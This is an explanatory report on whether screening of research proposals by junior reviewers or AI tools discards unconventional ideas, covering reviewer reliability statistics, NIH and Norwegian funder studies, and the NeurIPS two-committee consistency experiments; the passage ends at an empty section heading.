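# Does screening by junior reviewers discard unconventional research proposals?

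## What is staged screening by junior reviewers, and how can it fail?

Staged screening is a way of judging research proposals in rounds, with less experienced or cheaper readers going first and experts choosing the winners at the end. The first round, called a screen, saves experts a great deal of time by rejecting some submissions before experts read them. Funders, prize contests and academic conferences all use screens, and some give the first reading to junior reviewers, who have little experience of reviewing or of research but may know the topic well. They are usually students or recent graduates. An unconventional proposal, meaning one that departs from the methods or assumptions common in its field, may look bad to these reviewers, and if they reject it, the experts never see it.

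### From submission to award

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, commissioned the *Review of peer review* (2023) to compare 38 ways of changing grant review. The report describes how the process usually works without a screen. After an applicant submits an application, administrative staff check that it is eligible and complete. Two or three outside experts then review it in writing, a panel ranks all the applications, and the funder's leadership approves the list.

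Screening comes after the eligibility check. The eligibility check rejects applicants on matters of fact, while screening requires judgement about merit or fit. The screeners read every eligible proposal and score or sort it, a rule turns their verdicts into a pass or a rejection, and experts review the proposals that pass. In most schemes, nobody reads the rejected proposals again. Drawing on a study of 959 proposals to an Indian national programme, Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* that a weak proposal that passes the screen takes up some reviewer time and then fails at the next stage, but a good proposal that the screen rejects cannot be recovered.

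Schemes differ in who reads first, what they read and what rule decides.

The first reader varies between schemes. Contests such as the AI Alignment Awards, which offered prizes for AI safety research, have used less senior judges in the first round, and large machine-learning conferences, which now receive tens of thousands of papers, rely on graduate students to fill out their reviewer pools. In Indian public funding, according to Nagarajappa and colleagues, the first reader is typically a programme officer, a scientist on the agency's staff who works fast and by rule of thumb. UKRI announced in September 2026 that it would test initial triage by its own staff, including outright rejection, and make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants of all ranks review one another's proposals. Where funders cap the number of applications per university, the universities make the first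 selection. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) reports a concern that universities have less practice at this than funders do, though the evidence is anecdotal.

AI models now do some first readings too. The "la Caixa" Foundation, a large Spanish charity, uses them to flag biomedical proposals that look unlikely to win funding. Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that CRANE, a cybersecurity research network with UKRI funding, used an AI tool to reject half the applications to one call before any person had read them. Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by 'AI triage' to be reassessed* (2026) reported that the network had agreed to redo the review after an outcry. The European Research Council's guidelines for reviewers, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*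 (2026), bar them from having an AI system assess a proposal's merit, or even summarise it to save reading the whole.

The first reader may see anything from a paragraph to the full application. Many funders ask for an expression of interest, perhaps a short project description and a CV, and invite full proposals only from those who pass. Others use the same document at both stages. The automated methods in the Indian study worked mainly from each proposal's statement of objectives, while the la Caixa models process the complete text. A short outline probably hurts an unusual proposal more than an ordinary one, because a reader can fill in the missing steps of a familiar method but needs an unfamiliar one to be explained and justified.

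The decision rule can greatly affect whether an unusual proposal survives. Suppose three juniors read a good but unusual proposal, and each has a 40% chance of liking it, independently of the others. If all three must approve, the proposal survives about 6% of the time. If a majority is enough, it survives 35% of the time. Under a champion rule, which advances a proposal if a single reviewer strongly favours it, it survives 78% of the time. But the champion rule also sends more weak proposals to the experts. A proposal that each junior has only a 10% chance of liking advances 3% of the time under a majority rule and 27% of the time under a champion rule. Averaging scores also tends to reject proposals that divide reviewers. A proposal with scores of 9, 3 and 3 out of ten averages 5, so it ranks below one that every reviewer scores 6.

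Panels can come close to giving each reviewer a veto without ever adopting that rule. UKRI's review cites a finding that one poor report is often enough to get an application rejected. It also describes a countermeasure, the "wildcard", which lets each panel member guarantee funding for one proposal regardless of its ranking. Wildcards account for 11 of 183 grants at the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany. Panel members at the Austrian Science Fund had wildcards in three calls but never used one.

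The la Caixa screen is designed to favour keeping proposals in. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes three language models that the foundation's team trained on past proposals and their review scores. The system flags a proposal only if all three models place it in the bottom class. Two people who have sat on earlier selection committees then look at the proposal, and it goes to full review if either has a reasonable doubt.

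### Why funders screen

Expert reviewers' time is scarce, and most proposals fail. The la Caixa programme receives 500 to 700 applications a year, uses about 200 reviewers and funds roughly one proposal in 15 or 20, so most of the reviewing goes into proposals that win nothing. The load is also growing. *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, a summary by the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) of a commentary in *Nature*, reports that applications to 12 funders in six countries rose 57% between 2022 and 2025, with increases ranging from 14% for one British fellowship scheme to 142% for a European one. The commentary suggests that AI writing tools explain much of the rise. At UKRI, according to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, the number of grants halved in seven years while applications rose by more than 80%, which would cut an applicant's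 chances to less than a third of what they were.

UKRI's review reports that two-stage assessment halved the burden of written review at Wellcome, a British medical charity, and cut the cost of a round by 40% at the National Institute for Health and Care Research. But the saving depends on rejecting many applicants early. Researchers who studied the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme found that second-stage applications were about as long as single-stage ones, and calculated that the first stage had to reject at least 65% of applicants to save any effort overall. A funder that adopts screening to save work therefore has a reason to make it strict.

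### Counting what a screen loses

Suppose a funder receives 200 proposals and would fund 20 of them if experts read them all. Instead, junior reviewers read them first and pass 60 on to the experts. Those 60 include only 14 of the 20, so the experts never see the other six.

| | Experts would fund | Experts would not fund | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juniors pass | 14 | 46 | 60 |
| Juniors reject | 6 | 134 | 140 |
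| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

If each proposal needs three expert reviews of two hours each, the screen cuts the experts' work from 1,200 hours to 360. But it also produces six false rejections, which are proposals that the screen rejects but the later stage would have accepted.

Those six proposals give two different rates. The error rate among rejects is their share of everything the screen rejected, which is 6/140, or 4.3%. The miss rate is their share of everything the later stage would have accepted had it seen the whole pile, which is 6/20, or 30%. A funder could therefore truthfully report that its junior reviewers were right about more than 95% of the proposals they rejected, even though they had discarded nearly a third of those it would otherwise have accepted.

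The first figure, the error rate among rejects, is low mainly because good proposals are rare. It equals the miss rate multiplied by the number of fundable proposals and divided by the number of rejects, here 0.30 × 20/140. If the juniors had rejected all 20 fundable proposals, the error rate would have been only 14.3%, and the funder could still have said that six in seven rejections were correct. Choosing the 60 survivors at random would give about 10%. The error rate also falls when the funder can support fewer proposals. If the experts could fund only ten and the juniors rejected three of them, the miss rate would still be 30%, but the error rate among rejects would fall to 2.1%.

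So the two measures can rank screens in opposite orders. Nagarajappa and colleagues compared a simple keyword-matching method and a large language model against a committee's choice of which proposals should go on to peer review. Keyword matching wrongly rejected 68 proposals. These made up 11.5% of its 589 rejections, well above the 4.3% in the invented round. Yet its miss rate was lower, at 21% (68 of 323), because the committee selected a third of all proposals, rather than a tenth as in the invented round. The language model did badly on both measures. Of its 715 rejections, 175 were wrong (24.5%), which meant it rejected 54% of the proposals the committee had selected. These errors are hard to see from its overall accuracy of 72%. The team had added strict exclusion rules on top of the model, so a more lenient set-up might have wrongly rejected fewer proposals.

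An overall miss rate can hide a higher miss rate for unconventional proposals. Suppose four of the 20 fundable proposals in the invented round are unconventional, and all four are among the six that the juniors reject. The overall miss rate is still 30%, but it is 100% for unconventional proposals and 12.5% for the rest.

In a real round, the funder could find the six only if experts read the rejected proposals, and few funders pay for that. The la Caixa team did this once, in 2022, when they secretly ran their models alongside an ordinary round in which all 546 eligible proposals went to full review. The models flagged 116 proposals and the human checkers restored 30. Of the 86 that the screen would have removed, one won funding. The screen was therefore wrong about 1.2% of the proposals it rejected and, at the programme's usual success rate, would have missed around 3% of the winners. That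 is a good result for a lenient screen. But Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that the winning project it would have removed looked very different from what normally succeeds in the programme, and both human checkers had agreed to drop it.

A cheaper method is the audit sample, a random selection of rejected submissions that the funder sends to full review. The sample has to be fairly large. In the invented round, an audit of 20 of the 140 rejects would have a 39% chance of missing all six.

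### Agreement and worth

All these figures are based on the assumption that the experts' verdict is right. Whether that assumption is justified depends on two properties that are easily confused. Inter-rater reliability is how closely different reviewers' scores for the same submissions agree, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. Validity is how well the scores reflect the work's real worth.

Reviewers can agree closely and all be wrong. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, imagine two projects on AI-driven news systems. One concerns a language with few speakers and has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no partner in the news business. The other concerns English and already has data and early results. Every panel, year after year, could reasonably find the English project more feasible, and the other language would stay poorly studied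 because it was poorly studied before. The panels' scores would be highly reliable, but they would measure how ready a project is, not how much its question is worth.

Some schemes reward reviewers for agreeing with each other. In 2013 the US National Science Foundation had applicants rank seven rival proposals each. To discourage sabotage, it gave them bonus points on their own applications if their rankings were close to those of their fellow reviewers. The system saved time and money, but UKRI's review also reports a concern that it works against novel ideas. This is plausible because a reviewer who sees merit that others will miss risks losing bonus points by ranking the proposal highly. Training a model on past scores raises the same problem. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues acknowledge that close agreement with earlier reviewers may mean only that an algorithm has copied their biases,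 and they warned their human checkers that it might flag unusually innovative proposals for being unlike earlier ones.

Low reliability is also harmful because it makes the outcome depend on who happens to read the proposal. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, found an average correlation of only 0.24 between reviewers of the same British grant applications, and 0.38 among panel members. Panels normally see the outside reviewers' reports, so some of the extra agreement may come from reading the same reports rather than from better judgement.

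How much this matters for a screen depends on how many proposals it removes. UKRI's review concludes that peer review reliably identifies the very best applications and the hopeless ones, but is close to arbitrary in the upper middle. Removing the bottom sixth, as the la Caixa trial would have done, therefore relies on judgements that reviewers make well. Removing half, or the 65% needed to save work in Horizon 2020, moves the cutoff closer to the upper middle, where their judgements are least reliable.

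There is no easy way to check whether a reviewer was right about a proposal for open-ended research, meaning research that has no answer key and whose worth may show only years later. A funder can wait ten years and look at the results, but only if somebody paid for the work, and rejected projects often never happen. Most studies of screening therefore measure a substitute, such as a later committee's decision or a citation count, and their findings are only as good as that substitute.

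No one of these measures can settle whether junior screening discards unconventional ideas, but the question can be split into three that evidence can address. The first is whether juniors judge differently from senior experts. If both score the same proposals in much the same way, replacing one group with the other gains nothing. The second is whether reviewers of any rank mark unconventional work down. A miss rate cannot detect this, because a proposal that the experts would also have rejected does not count as a false rejection, however good it was. The third is whether an extra stage loses good proposals regardless of who staffs it. If a proposal has a 70% chance of pleasing each of two independent sets of readers, and needs both, its chance of an award is 49%.

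## How far do reviewers agree about the same proposal?

To compare junior reviewers with experts, we need to know how far experts agree with one another. If two experienced scientists often score the same proposal very differently, a junior reviewer who disagrees with one of them may still be as good a judge as the other. Researchers have reported everything from no agreement to fairly good agreement. Much of that variation comes from which proposals they chose to compare.

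### Measuring agreement

The standard measure of inter-rater reliability is the intraclass correlation. Scores vary partly because proposals differ and partly because reviewers of the same proposal differ. The intraclass correlation, r, is the first part as a share of the total:

r = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance among reviewers of the same proposal)

Suppose proposals are scored on a nine-point scale, and the variance is 0.5 between proposals and 2 among reviewers of the same proposal. Then r is 0.5/2.5, or 0.2. Most proposals' long-run average scores would lie within a point of the overall mean, while two reviewers' scores for the same proposal would typically differ by a point or two.

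In the simplest model, r is also the correlation between two reviewers' scores of the same proposals. Yusuf found a correlation of 0.24 among reviewers of British grant applications. Under this model, about a quarter of the variation in single scores came from the proposals. The rest came from the reviewers, including how strict they were, what they cared about, what they misread, and perhaps the day they did the scoring.

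Funders usually average several scores, and this helps because the reviewers' quirks partly cancel out while the proposal stays the same. With k reviewers, the second variance in the denominator shrinks to one k-th of its size. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

If a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.2, three reviewers together have a reliability of 0.43. Four reach 0.5, and it takes 16 to reach 0.8. The gains shrink quickly, from 0.23 when going from one reviewer to three to less than 0.04 when going from 13 to 16.

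The formula works only if reviewers' errors are independent. If three junior reviewers who took similar courses share a blind spot, averaging their scores does not correct it, and their common mistake looks like agreement.

### The pessimistic studies

The most discouraging result comes from a study of reviewing at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) by a University of Wisconsin–Madison team that included Elizabeth Pier and Molly Carnes. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, explains that the team staged its own reviews because records of real ones were not available. The team had 43 reviewers score 25 real applications that the NIH had funded, some straight away and others only after revision.

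The estimated reliability of a single score was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. Two reviewers of the same application agreed no more than two reviewers of different applications.

Pier's team also counted the strengths and weaknesses that each reviewer listed. Each reviewer was consistent in converting weaknesses into scores, but reviewers differed in how they did it. Four listed weaknesses might mean a good score from one reviewer and a mediocre one from another. Carnes and Pier (2017) found in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* that discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between panels.

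Twenty-five applications is a small sample. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, used a much larger experiment. In it, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 applications for the R01, the NIH's main research grant. More than half the reviewers had served on an NIH panel. About 26 people read each application, far more than in a real round and enough to separate the proposal's effect on the score from the reviewer's. The NIH had funded half the applications on the first attempt. The other half were first versions that it had rejected and later funded after revision.

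Forscher and colleagues estimate that the average of three reviewers' overall scores has a reliability of 0.2, and that a funder would need 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. Applying the Spearman-Brown formula to the three-reviewer estimate gives a reliability of only about 0.08 for a single reviewer.

Reviewers were especially inconsistent in rating a project's significance and innovation. For significance, reaching a reliability of even 0.5 would take 17 reviewers if the funder needs only the ranking, and 21 if it needs the score itself. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, where three reviewers reached a reliability of 0.29 to 0.35, possibly because they can count an applicant's papers and grants. This puts an unconventional proposal from someone without a track record at a disadvantage, because its case probably rests on significance and innovation, where scores depend most on who the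 reviewers are.

The written comments were no more consistent. Forscher and colleagues counted words of praise, criticism and the like, and found that the counts depended far more on the reviewer than on the proposal. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 would have taken at least 86 reviewers. Counting words is, however, a crude way to analyze a critique.

For *Chance and consensus in peer review* (1981), Cole, Cole and Simon had new reviewers evaluate 150 proposals to the National Science Foundation. They concluded that getting a grant depended to a significant extent on chance. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee cite the experiment as evidence for the "luck of the reviewer draw" in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*.

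*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) uses real scores from 134,991 reviews collected from four Norwegian funders. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across funders. Applications typically received three to five reviews, and the average scores had reliabilities of 0.50 to 0.65. These are well above the figures from the two NIH experiments, but a funder would still need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability.

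Hesselberg and colleagues calculated from the Norwegian data that removing all differences in how strict or lenient reviewers are would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Reviewers in these data mostly disagree about particular proposals, so a funder could not fix this by adjusting each reviewer's scores for strictness. The share of younger reviewers made no clear difference to disagreement, although age is only a rough measure of experience.

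### Strong proposals are hard to tell apart

Reliability depends on the proposals as well as on the reviewers. Two people who guess heights by eye will agree well about a crowd of adults and children and poorly about a basketball team. Their errors are about as large in both cases, but the players' heights vary less, so the errors make up more of the variation in the guesses. Statisticians call this range restriction. In the formula for r, it reduces the variance between proposals but not the variance among reviewers.

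All 25 of Pier's applications had won funding, so they covered a narrower range of quality than applications in general. Her team acknowledged that it could not say whether its findings would hold for all applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, tested whether this narrow range mattered, using two sets of real scores that covered everything from the best proposals to the worst. One set came from 72 applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences, and the other from a sample of 2,076 R01 applications to the NIH. A single reviewer's reliability was 0.37 in the first set and 0.34 in the second. For the average of three reviewers, it was 0.64 and 0.61.

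Erosheva and colleagues then ranked the proposals by average score and recalculated reliability for the best ones alone. Reviewers had shown good agreement across all the proposals, but reliability fell to zero or nearly zero in both sets once roughly the bottom 30% were dropped. When they instead started with the lowest-ranked proposals and added better ones, reliability began to rise after they had included 40% to 45% of the proposals, so reviewers separated weak proposals better than strong ones.

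The estimates from several funders fit this pattern.

| Applications | Quality range | One reviewer | Average (number of reviewers) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150, US National Science Foundation | Full | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about 4) | Erosheva and colleagues |
| 8,329, Austrian Science Fund | Full | 0.26 | 0.50 (about 3) | Erosheva and colleagues |
| 2,076, NIH | Full | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) | Erosheva and colleagues |
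| 24,690, four Norwegian funders | Full | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65 (3 to 5) | Hesselberg and colleagues |
| 48, NIH | All eventually funded | about 0.08 | 0.2 (3) | Forscher and colleagues |
| 25, NIH | All funded | 0 | 0 (2 to 4) | Erosheva and colleagues, on Pier's study |

Some of the apparent dispute is also about which numbers to call good. Erosheva and colleagues call 0.61 good because the scale they use counts 0.6 to 0.74 as good. Hesselberg and colleagues use a threshold of 0.75, so they describe similar numbers as a problem.

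Range restriction probably does not explain all of Pier's result. Erosheva and colleagues selected proposals using the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which removes most of the spread in the averages and pushes the estimate closer to zero than selection on independent scores would. The NIH had picked Pier's applications using other reviewers' scores. If a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.34 over the full range, and a funder keeps the top 18% as rated by three other reviewers, reliability among the funded proposals should still be about 0.2, assuming normally distributed scores. Pier's whole confidence interval lies below that, as does the figure of 0.08 from the 48 applications. Either strong proposals are even harder to tell apart than this simple model predicts, or reviewers are less consistent in a staged exercise than in a real one.

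Reviewers can also give similar scores and still produce unreliable rankings. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest gaps between reviewers, who differed from an application's mean score by an average of only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Yet it also had the lowest reliability, 0.18, because nearly all its applications received similar scores. A narrow range of scores may also explain the findings of Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015) in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*. They report very high agreement among experts who judged proposals to a large European Union fellowship programme, and note that scores there were generally high. When almost all scores are high, reviewers will seem to agree even if they would rank the proposals quite differently.

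The range-restriction argument is mostly reassuring about screening. Screening covers all proposals, including hopeless ones, so the figures near 0.35 for one reviewer and 0.6 for three are a better guide to it than Pier's figure of zero. But those higher figures come from experienced reviewers, and a screen may use junior ones.

How much protection they give depends on how many people read each proposal and what share of proposals the screen rejects. The following estimates again assume that scores follow a normal distribution, and they apply to a proposal that would rank in the top tenth by its average score from a very large pool of similar reviewers. If the screen rejects the lower half, the proposal has about a 2% chance of rejection with three reviewers and 11% with one. If the screen rejects 70%, the chances rise to about 11% and 28%. Peer review may be reliable enough for a lenient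 screen with several readers but not for a strict one with a single reader.

Agreement to reject a proposal is also weaker evidence that reviewers share a view of it than it seems. Gallo and colleagues (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, drew a hypothetical funding line at 2.0 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5. Pairs of reviewers put 81–82% of the poorer applications on the same side of the line, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Three-quarters of the scale is on the unfundable side, so two reviewers can easily both score a proposal there without seeing the same faults. Reviewers' scores differed more for the poorer applications than for the better ones.

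Erosheva and colleagues also suggest separating two tasks, catching weak proposals and comparing strong ones, perhaps with different reviewers for each. This is an argument for having some kind of first stage. Both the NIH and the American Institute of Biological Sciences asked reviewers to rate each proposal against all possible submissions, which may have encouraged them to concentrate on catching the weak ones. The same reviewers might make finer distinctions if a funder gave them only strong proposals to compare.

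### Should reviewers agree?

Another reply to the pessimists is that disagreement between reviewers need not be a defect. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, argues that competent reviewers can properly disagree about how to interpret and apply their discipline's criteria. One may think a project significant because it would settle an old dispute, while another thinks it insignificant because the dispute no longer matters. Funders sometimes want different readings, as when a programme officer sends a proposal to a statistician and a clinician. Choosing reviewers this way will lower the intraclass correlation between their scores.

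The Norwegian data give this view some support. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among specialists chosen for their knowledge of a proposal's topic than among ordinary panel members, though they had expected less. Specialists may know more of the questions on which informed people differ, but funders may also have sent them the most complex applications. Disagreement was about 6% lower among reviewers required to read in depth than among panel members, so extra effort seems to increase agreement a little.

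Even when reviewers disagree for good reasons, the outcome depends just as much on luck. Hesselberg and colleagues accept that some disagreement is useful, but object to a process in which an equally sensible choice of reviewers would have reversed the decision. An applicant rejected because a statistician happened to be on the panel that year is unlucky, even if the statistician's objection was reasonable.

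The intraclass correlation cannot distinguish reasoned disagreement from noise, because both count as variance among reviewers of the same proposal. Noise is a reason to add reviewers, while reasoned disagreement is a reason to reconsider the decision rule and perhaps replace averaging with a champion rule.

A screen can tolerate reasoned disagreement more easily than a final panel can, because it only has to decide whether an expert should read the proposal, not who gets the money. When reviewers disagree and both sides give good reasons, that is itself a good reason to let an expert read it. Many screens cannot use this information, for example because only one person does the first reading. A group of students with the same training may also agree more than a mixed panel of experts would, and a funder that judged its screen by reliability alone would mistake this for an improvement.

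### Agreement and later results

The scores for the investigator in the 48-application study show how scores can be reliable without being valid. If reviewers count publications, they will give consistent scores, but Forscher and colleagues point out that such shortcuts need not be valid. Low reliability does limit accuracy, because a score cannot correlate with anything else more strongly than the square root of its own reliability, which is 0.45 for a reliability of 0.2.

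To test whether scores predict results, Li and Agha (2015) examined what more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 produced, and found that projects with better scores were more productive. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025), grants that scored one standard deviation worse went on to receive 15% fewer citations, and they led to 14% fewer patents and 19% fewer papers with a high impact.

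Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, since the NIH now rarely funds anything below that. Within this group, scores explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, it would have picked 58% of the more-cited half, compared with 50% in a random draw. Among grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations. Only grants with scores in about the top 2% did noticeably better than the rest.

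These two findings are compatible, for the same reason that Pier's result is compatible with good agreement over the full range. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall accept that peer review can to some extent tell better proposals from worse ones over the whole range of scores, but they argue that it fails where the NIH draws its funding line. They also suspect that even the small correlation they found is partly spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, and more recent grants, which had to score better to win funding, benefited from the increase.

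Both analyses of how well reviewers' ratings predict results cover only grants that the NIH funded, but screening decisions concern lower-rated proposals. The belief that reviewers can safely identify hopeless proposals therefore rests mainly on their agreement about them.

Paper and citation counts are also poor measures of unconventional work. The NIH data cover papers published within five years of the award and their citations up to 2013. A project that spends four years building an instrument or developing a method can look like a failure on that measure, and so can one in a field with few researchers to cite it. Erosheva and colleagues note the objection that such counts miss novelty, rigour and potential.

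This objection could count for or against the reviewers. They may have seen value that citation counts missed, in which case their scores were better than Fang, Bowen and Casadevall's 1% suggests. But reviewers and the scientists who later cite the work belong to the same field and may well share its tastes. If both undervalue unfamiliar approaches, a low score will be followed by few citations, and the reviewers will appear to have been right.

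## Would a second committee make the same decisions?

A funder's decision rests on several scores and usually a discussion, so it could be more consistent than the individual reviews behind it. A consistency experiment tests this by having two independent committees decide on the same submissions. Funders rarely run one because it doubles the reviewing. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which ran the experiment in 2014 and 2021. Both times, each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted.

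### The two NeurIPS experiments

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the 2014 experiment they ran as the conference's programme chairs. They randomly selected about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions and randomly divided the reviewers into two committees. They assigned the area chairs, who oversee reviewers and recommend decisions, by hand so that both committees covered the same subjects. Each committee reviewed, discussed and decided on these papers without seeing the other's reviews. Of the 166 papers that went through the whole process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%.

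By 2021 the conference had grown more than fivefold, and many researchers complained that its decisions had become noisier. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the test on 882 papers to check this (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). They formed a separate pair of committees for each paper and told neither committee that the paper had a duplicate. The submitting authors knew, and answered each set of reviews separately. The conference accepted a paper if either committee did, unless the other had found a fatal flaw.

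| 2021 | Committee B accepts | Committee B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee A accepts | 99 | 107 | 206 |
| Committee A rejects | 96 | 580 | 676 |
| Total | 195 | 687 | 882 |

The 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews. The committees disagreed on 203 papers (107 + 96), or 23.0% of the total.

The committees agreed mostly on rejections. Together they accepted papers 401 times, and in 203 of those cases the other committee rejected the paper. The turnover, the share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejects, was therefore 50.6%. They also made 1,363 rejections, so a rejected paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee. All three percentages have the same numerator, the 203 papers on which the committees disagreed, but the denominators are all papers, all acceptances and all rejections.

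If each committee had accepted a random 22.7% of papers, the two would have disagreed on 35.1% of them (2 × 0.227 × 0.773), and turnover would have been 77.3%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often than that. The 2014 figures are similar, with a turnover of 49.4%, but they are based on only 87 acceptances. Cortes and Lawrence give a plausible range of roughly 38% to 64% for the share of accepted papers that would be accepted again in a rerun. Neither experiment suggests that growth had made decisions noisier.

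If one 2021 committee had acted as a screen for the other, its miss rate would have been about 50% and its error rate among rejects about 15%. That screen would have been very strict, passing only 23% of papers. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. If scores are normally distributed, this correlation implies that a first committee that rejected only the lower half would miss about 18% of the papers the second would accept. The same calculation gives a turnover of 49% at the real acceptance rate, close to the observed turnover.

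The 2021 experiment may have exaggerated the disagreement because some authors put more effort into answering the reviews of whichever copy had the better scores. For 50 papers, authors replied only on that copy, but the conference accepted just two of those papers, so they can account for only a few of the 203 splits. The effect of uneven effort on other papers is harder to rule out.

No large conference appears to have repeated the experiment in 2025 or 2026. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) mentions more first-time area chairs and several new sources of noise, but no second committee. The conference's 2026 experiment, described in NeurIPS's *AI Reviewing Experiment*, tests AI assistance for reviewers. More recent figures are therefore estimates from published scores. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, estimates that two committees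 would have disagreed on 20–25% of papers at ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025, with no clear trend. However, Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, use scores from before reviewers discussed the papers and estimate that the share of accepted papers that a rerun would also accept falls from 56% in 2023 to 47% in 2027.

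### Why the committees split

Many of the split papers were close calls. Area chairs could mark a decision as one that might move up or down a category. If a rejection and a marginal acceptance count as agreement, the share of split decisions in 2021 falls from 23% to 16%. Beygelzimer and colleagues also showed area chairs and their supervisors the other committee's reviews and received feedback on 99 of the 203 split papers. In 48% of responses, the respondents called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee had been right.

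Close calls do not explain all the disagreements between the committees. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite verdicts. Sometimes one committee found a faulty proof or very similar earlier work that the other missed. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) split the 2021 reviews into individual claims. Only 34.3% of the claims in one committee's reviews also appeared in the other's. The papers clearly refuted 18.2% of the criticisms that a reader could check against them. An AI model made those judgements using the final version of each paper, so some of the refuted criticisms may have been correct when the reviewers wrote them.

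Discussion barely brought the 2021 committees closer. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. This fits what Carnes and Pier found in grant panels, where discussion produced agreement within a panel but not between panels. Agreement rose more at a smaller conference. In 2018 Hannah Bast, a computer scientist at the University of Freiburg, had two committees of 12 review the same 51 submissions to the European Symposium on Algorithms. Her article in Communications of the ACM, *From the NIPS Experiment to the ESA Experiment*, reports that the rank correlation between the committees, among papers they at least considered accepting, rose from 0.46 to 0.63 after they discussed each paper. The organisers had reminded members to keep the discussions going, and the field is small and close-knit.

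Some of the disagreement would probably remain however careful the reviewers were. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after adjusting for how strict each reviewer was, half the variation in the 2014 scores came from opinions that other reviewers of the same paper did not share. In a 2021 survey, even co-authors, who know their papers better than any reviewer, disagreed about a third of the time on which of two joint papers was better.

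### Stricter selection leaves more to chance

The 2021 committees disagreed most about which papers were best. NeurIPS gives a few accepted papers a talk, called an oral, or a short spotlight, and presents the rest as posters. The committees chose 29 and 25 of the duplicated papers for these top two categories and agreed on only three. Each committee rejected 13 of the other's spotlights, out of 25 in one case and 23 in the other.

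Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest that choosing these papers is more subjective than scoring them, because the organisers also consider factors such as interest to a broad audience. But strict selection would increase turnover even if the criteria stayed the same. When a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, many of the accepted papers are far enough above the threshold that they can still get in after one unlucky review. Most accepted papers are only just above the threshold when the rate is 3%, and a large number of slightly weaker papers could displace them with one lucky review.

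Beygelzimer and colleagues recalculated turnover for stricter and more lenient versions of the conference, using the area chairs' notes on which decisions could move.

| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Turnover | Turnover by lot | Improvement on chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 89% | 97% | 8% |
| All except the most marginal posters | 16.0% | 63% | 84% | 25% |
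| Actual decisions | 22.7% | 51% | 77% | 35% |
| Actual decisions plus near misses | 34.4% | 43% | 66% | 35% |

Turnover would rise with strictness even if committees chose papers at random, so the last column is the fairer comparison. Based on that column, the 2021 chairs expect a much stricter conference to make more arbitrary decisions, but doubt that a more lenient one would be much less arbitrary than the current one. In a later simulation, reported in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), chance also played a larger part when the acceptance rate was lower.

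The normal model used above helps to separate the effect of strictness from that of subjective taste. With the same correlation between committees, it predicts a turnover of about 75% when each accepts 3.1% of papers. The actual turnover was 89%, so strictness alone could explain most of the increase. The rest may come from the looser criteria, or from chance, since so few papers were involved.

In Bast's experiment, too, the two committees agreed much more on clear rejects than on clear accepts. She counted a paper as a clear reject if at least one reviewer gave it the lowest score and none gave it a positive one. One committee had 20 clear rejects and the other had 17, and neither considered accepting any of the other's. Nine papers received only top scores from one committee, but the other committee rejected four of them. The test covered only 51 papers, but it suggests that a screen could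 remove around a third of submissions to a conference like this one while losing few that another committee would accept. A screen that tried to pick out the best tenth would be much less reliable.

### What became of the 2014 papers

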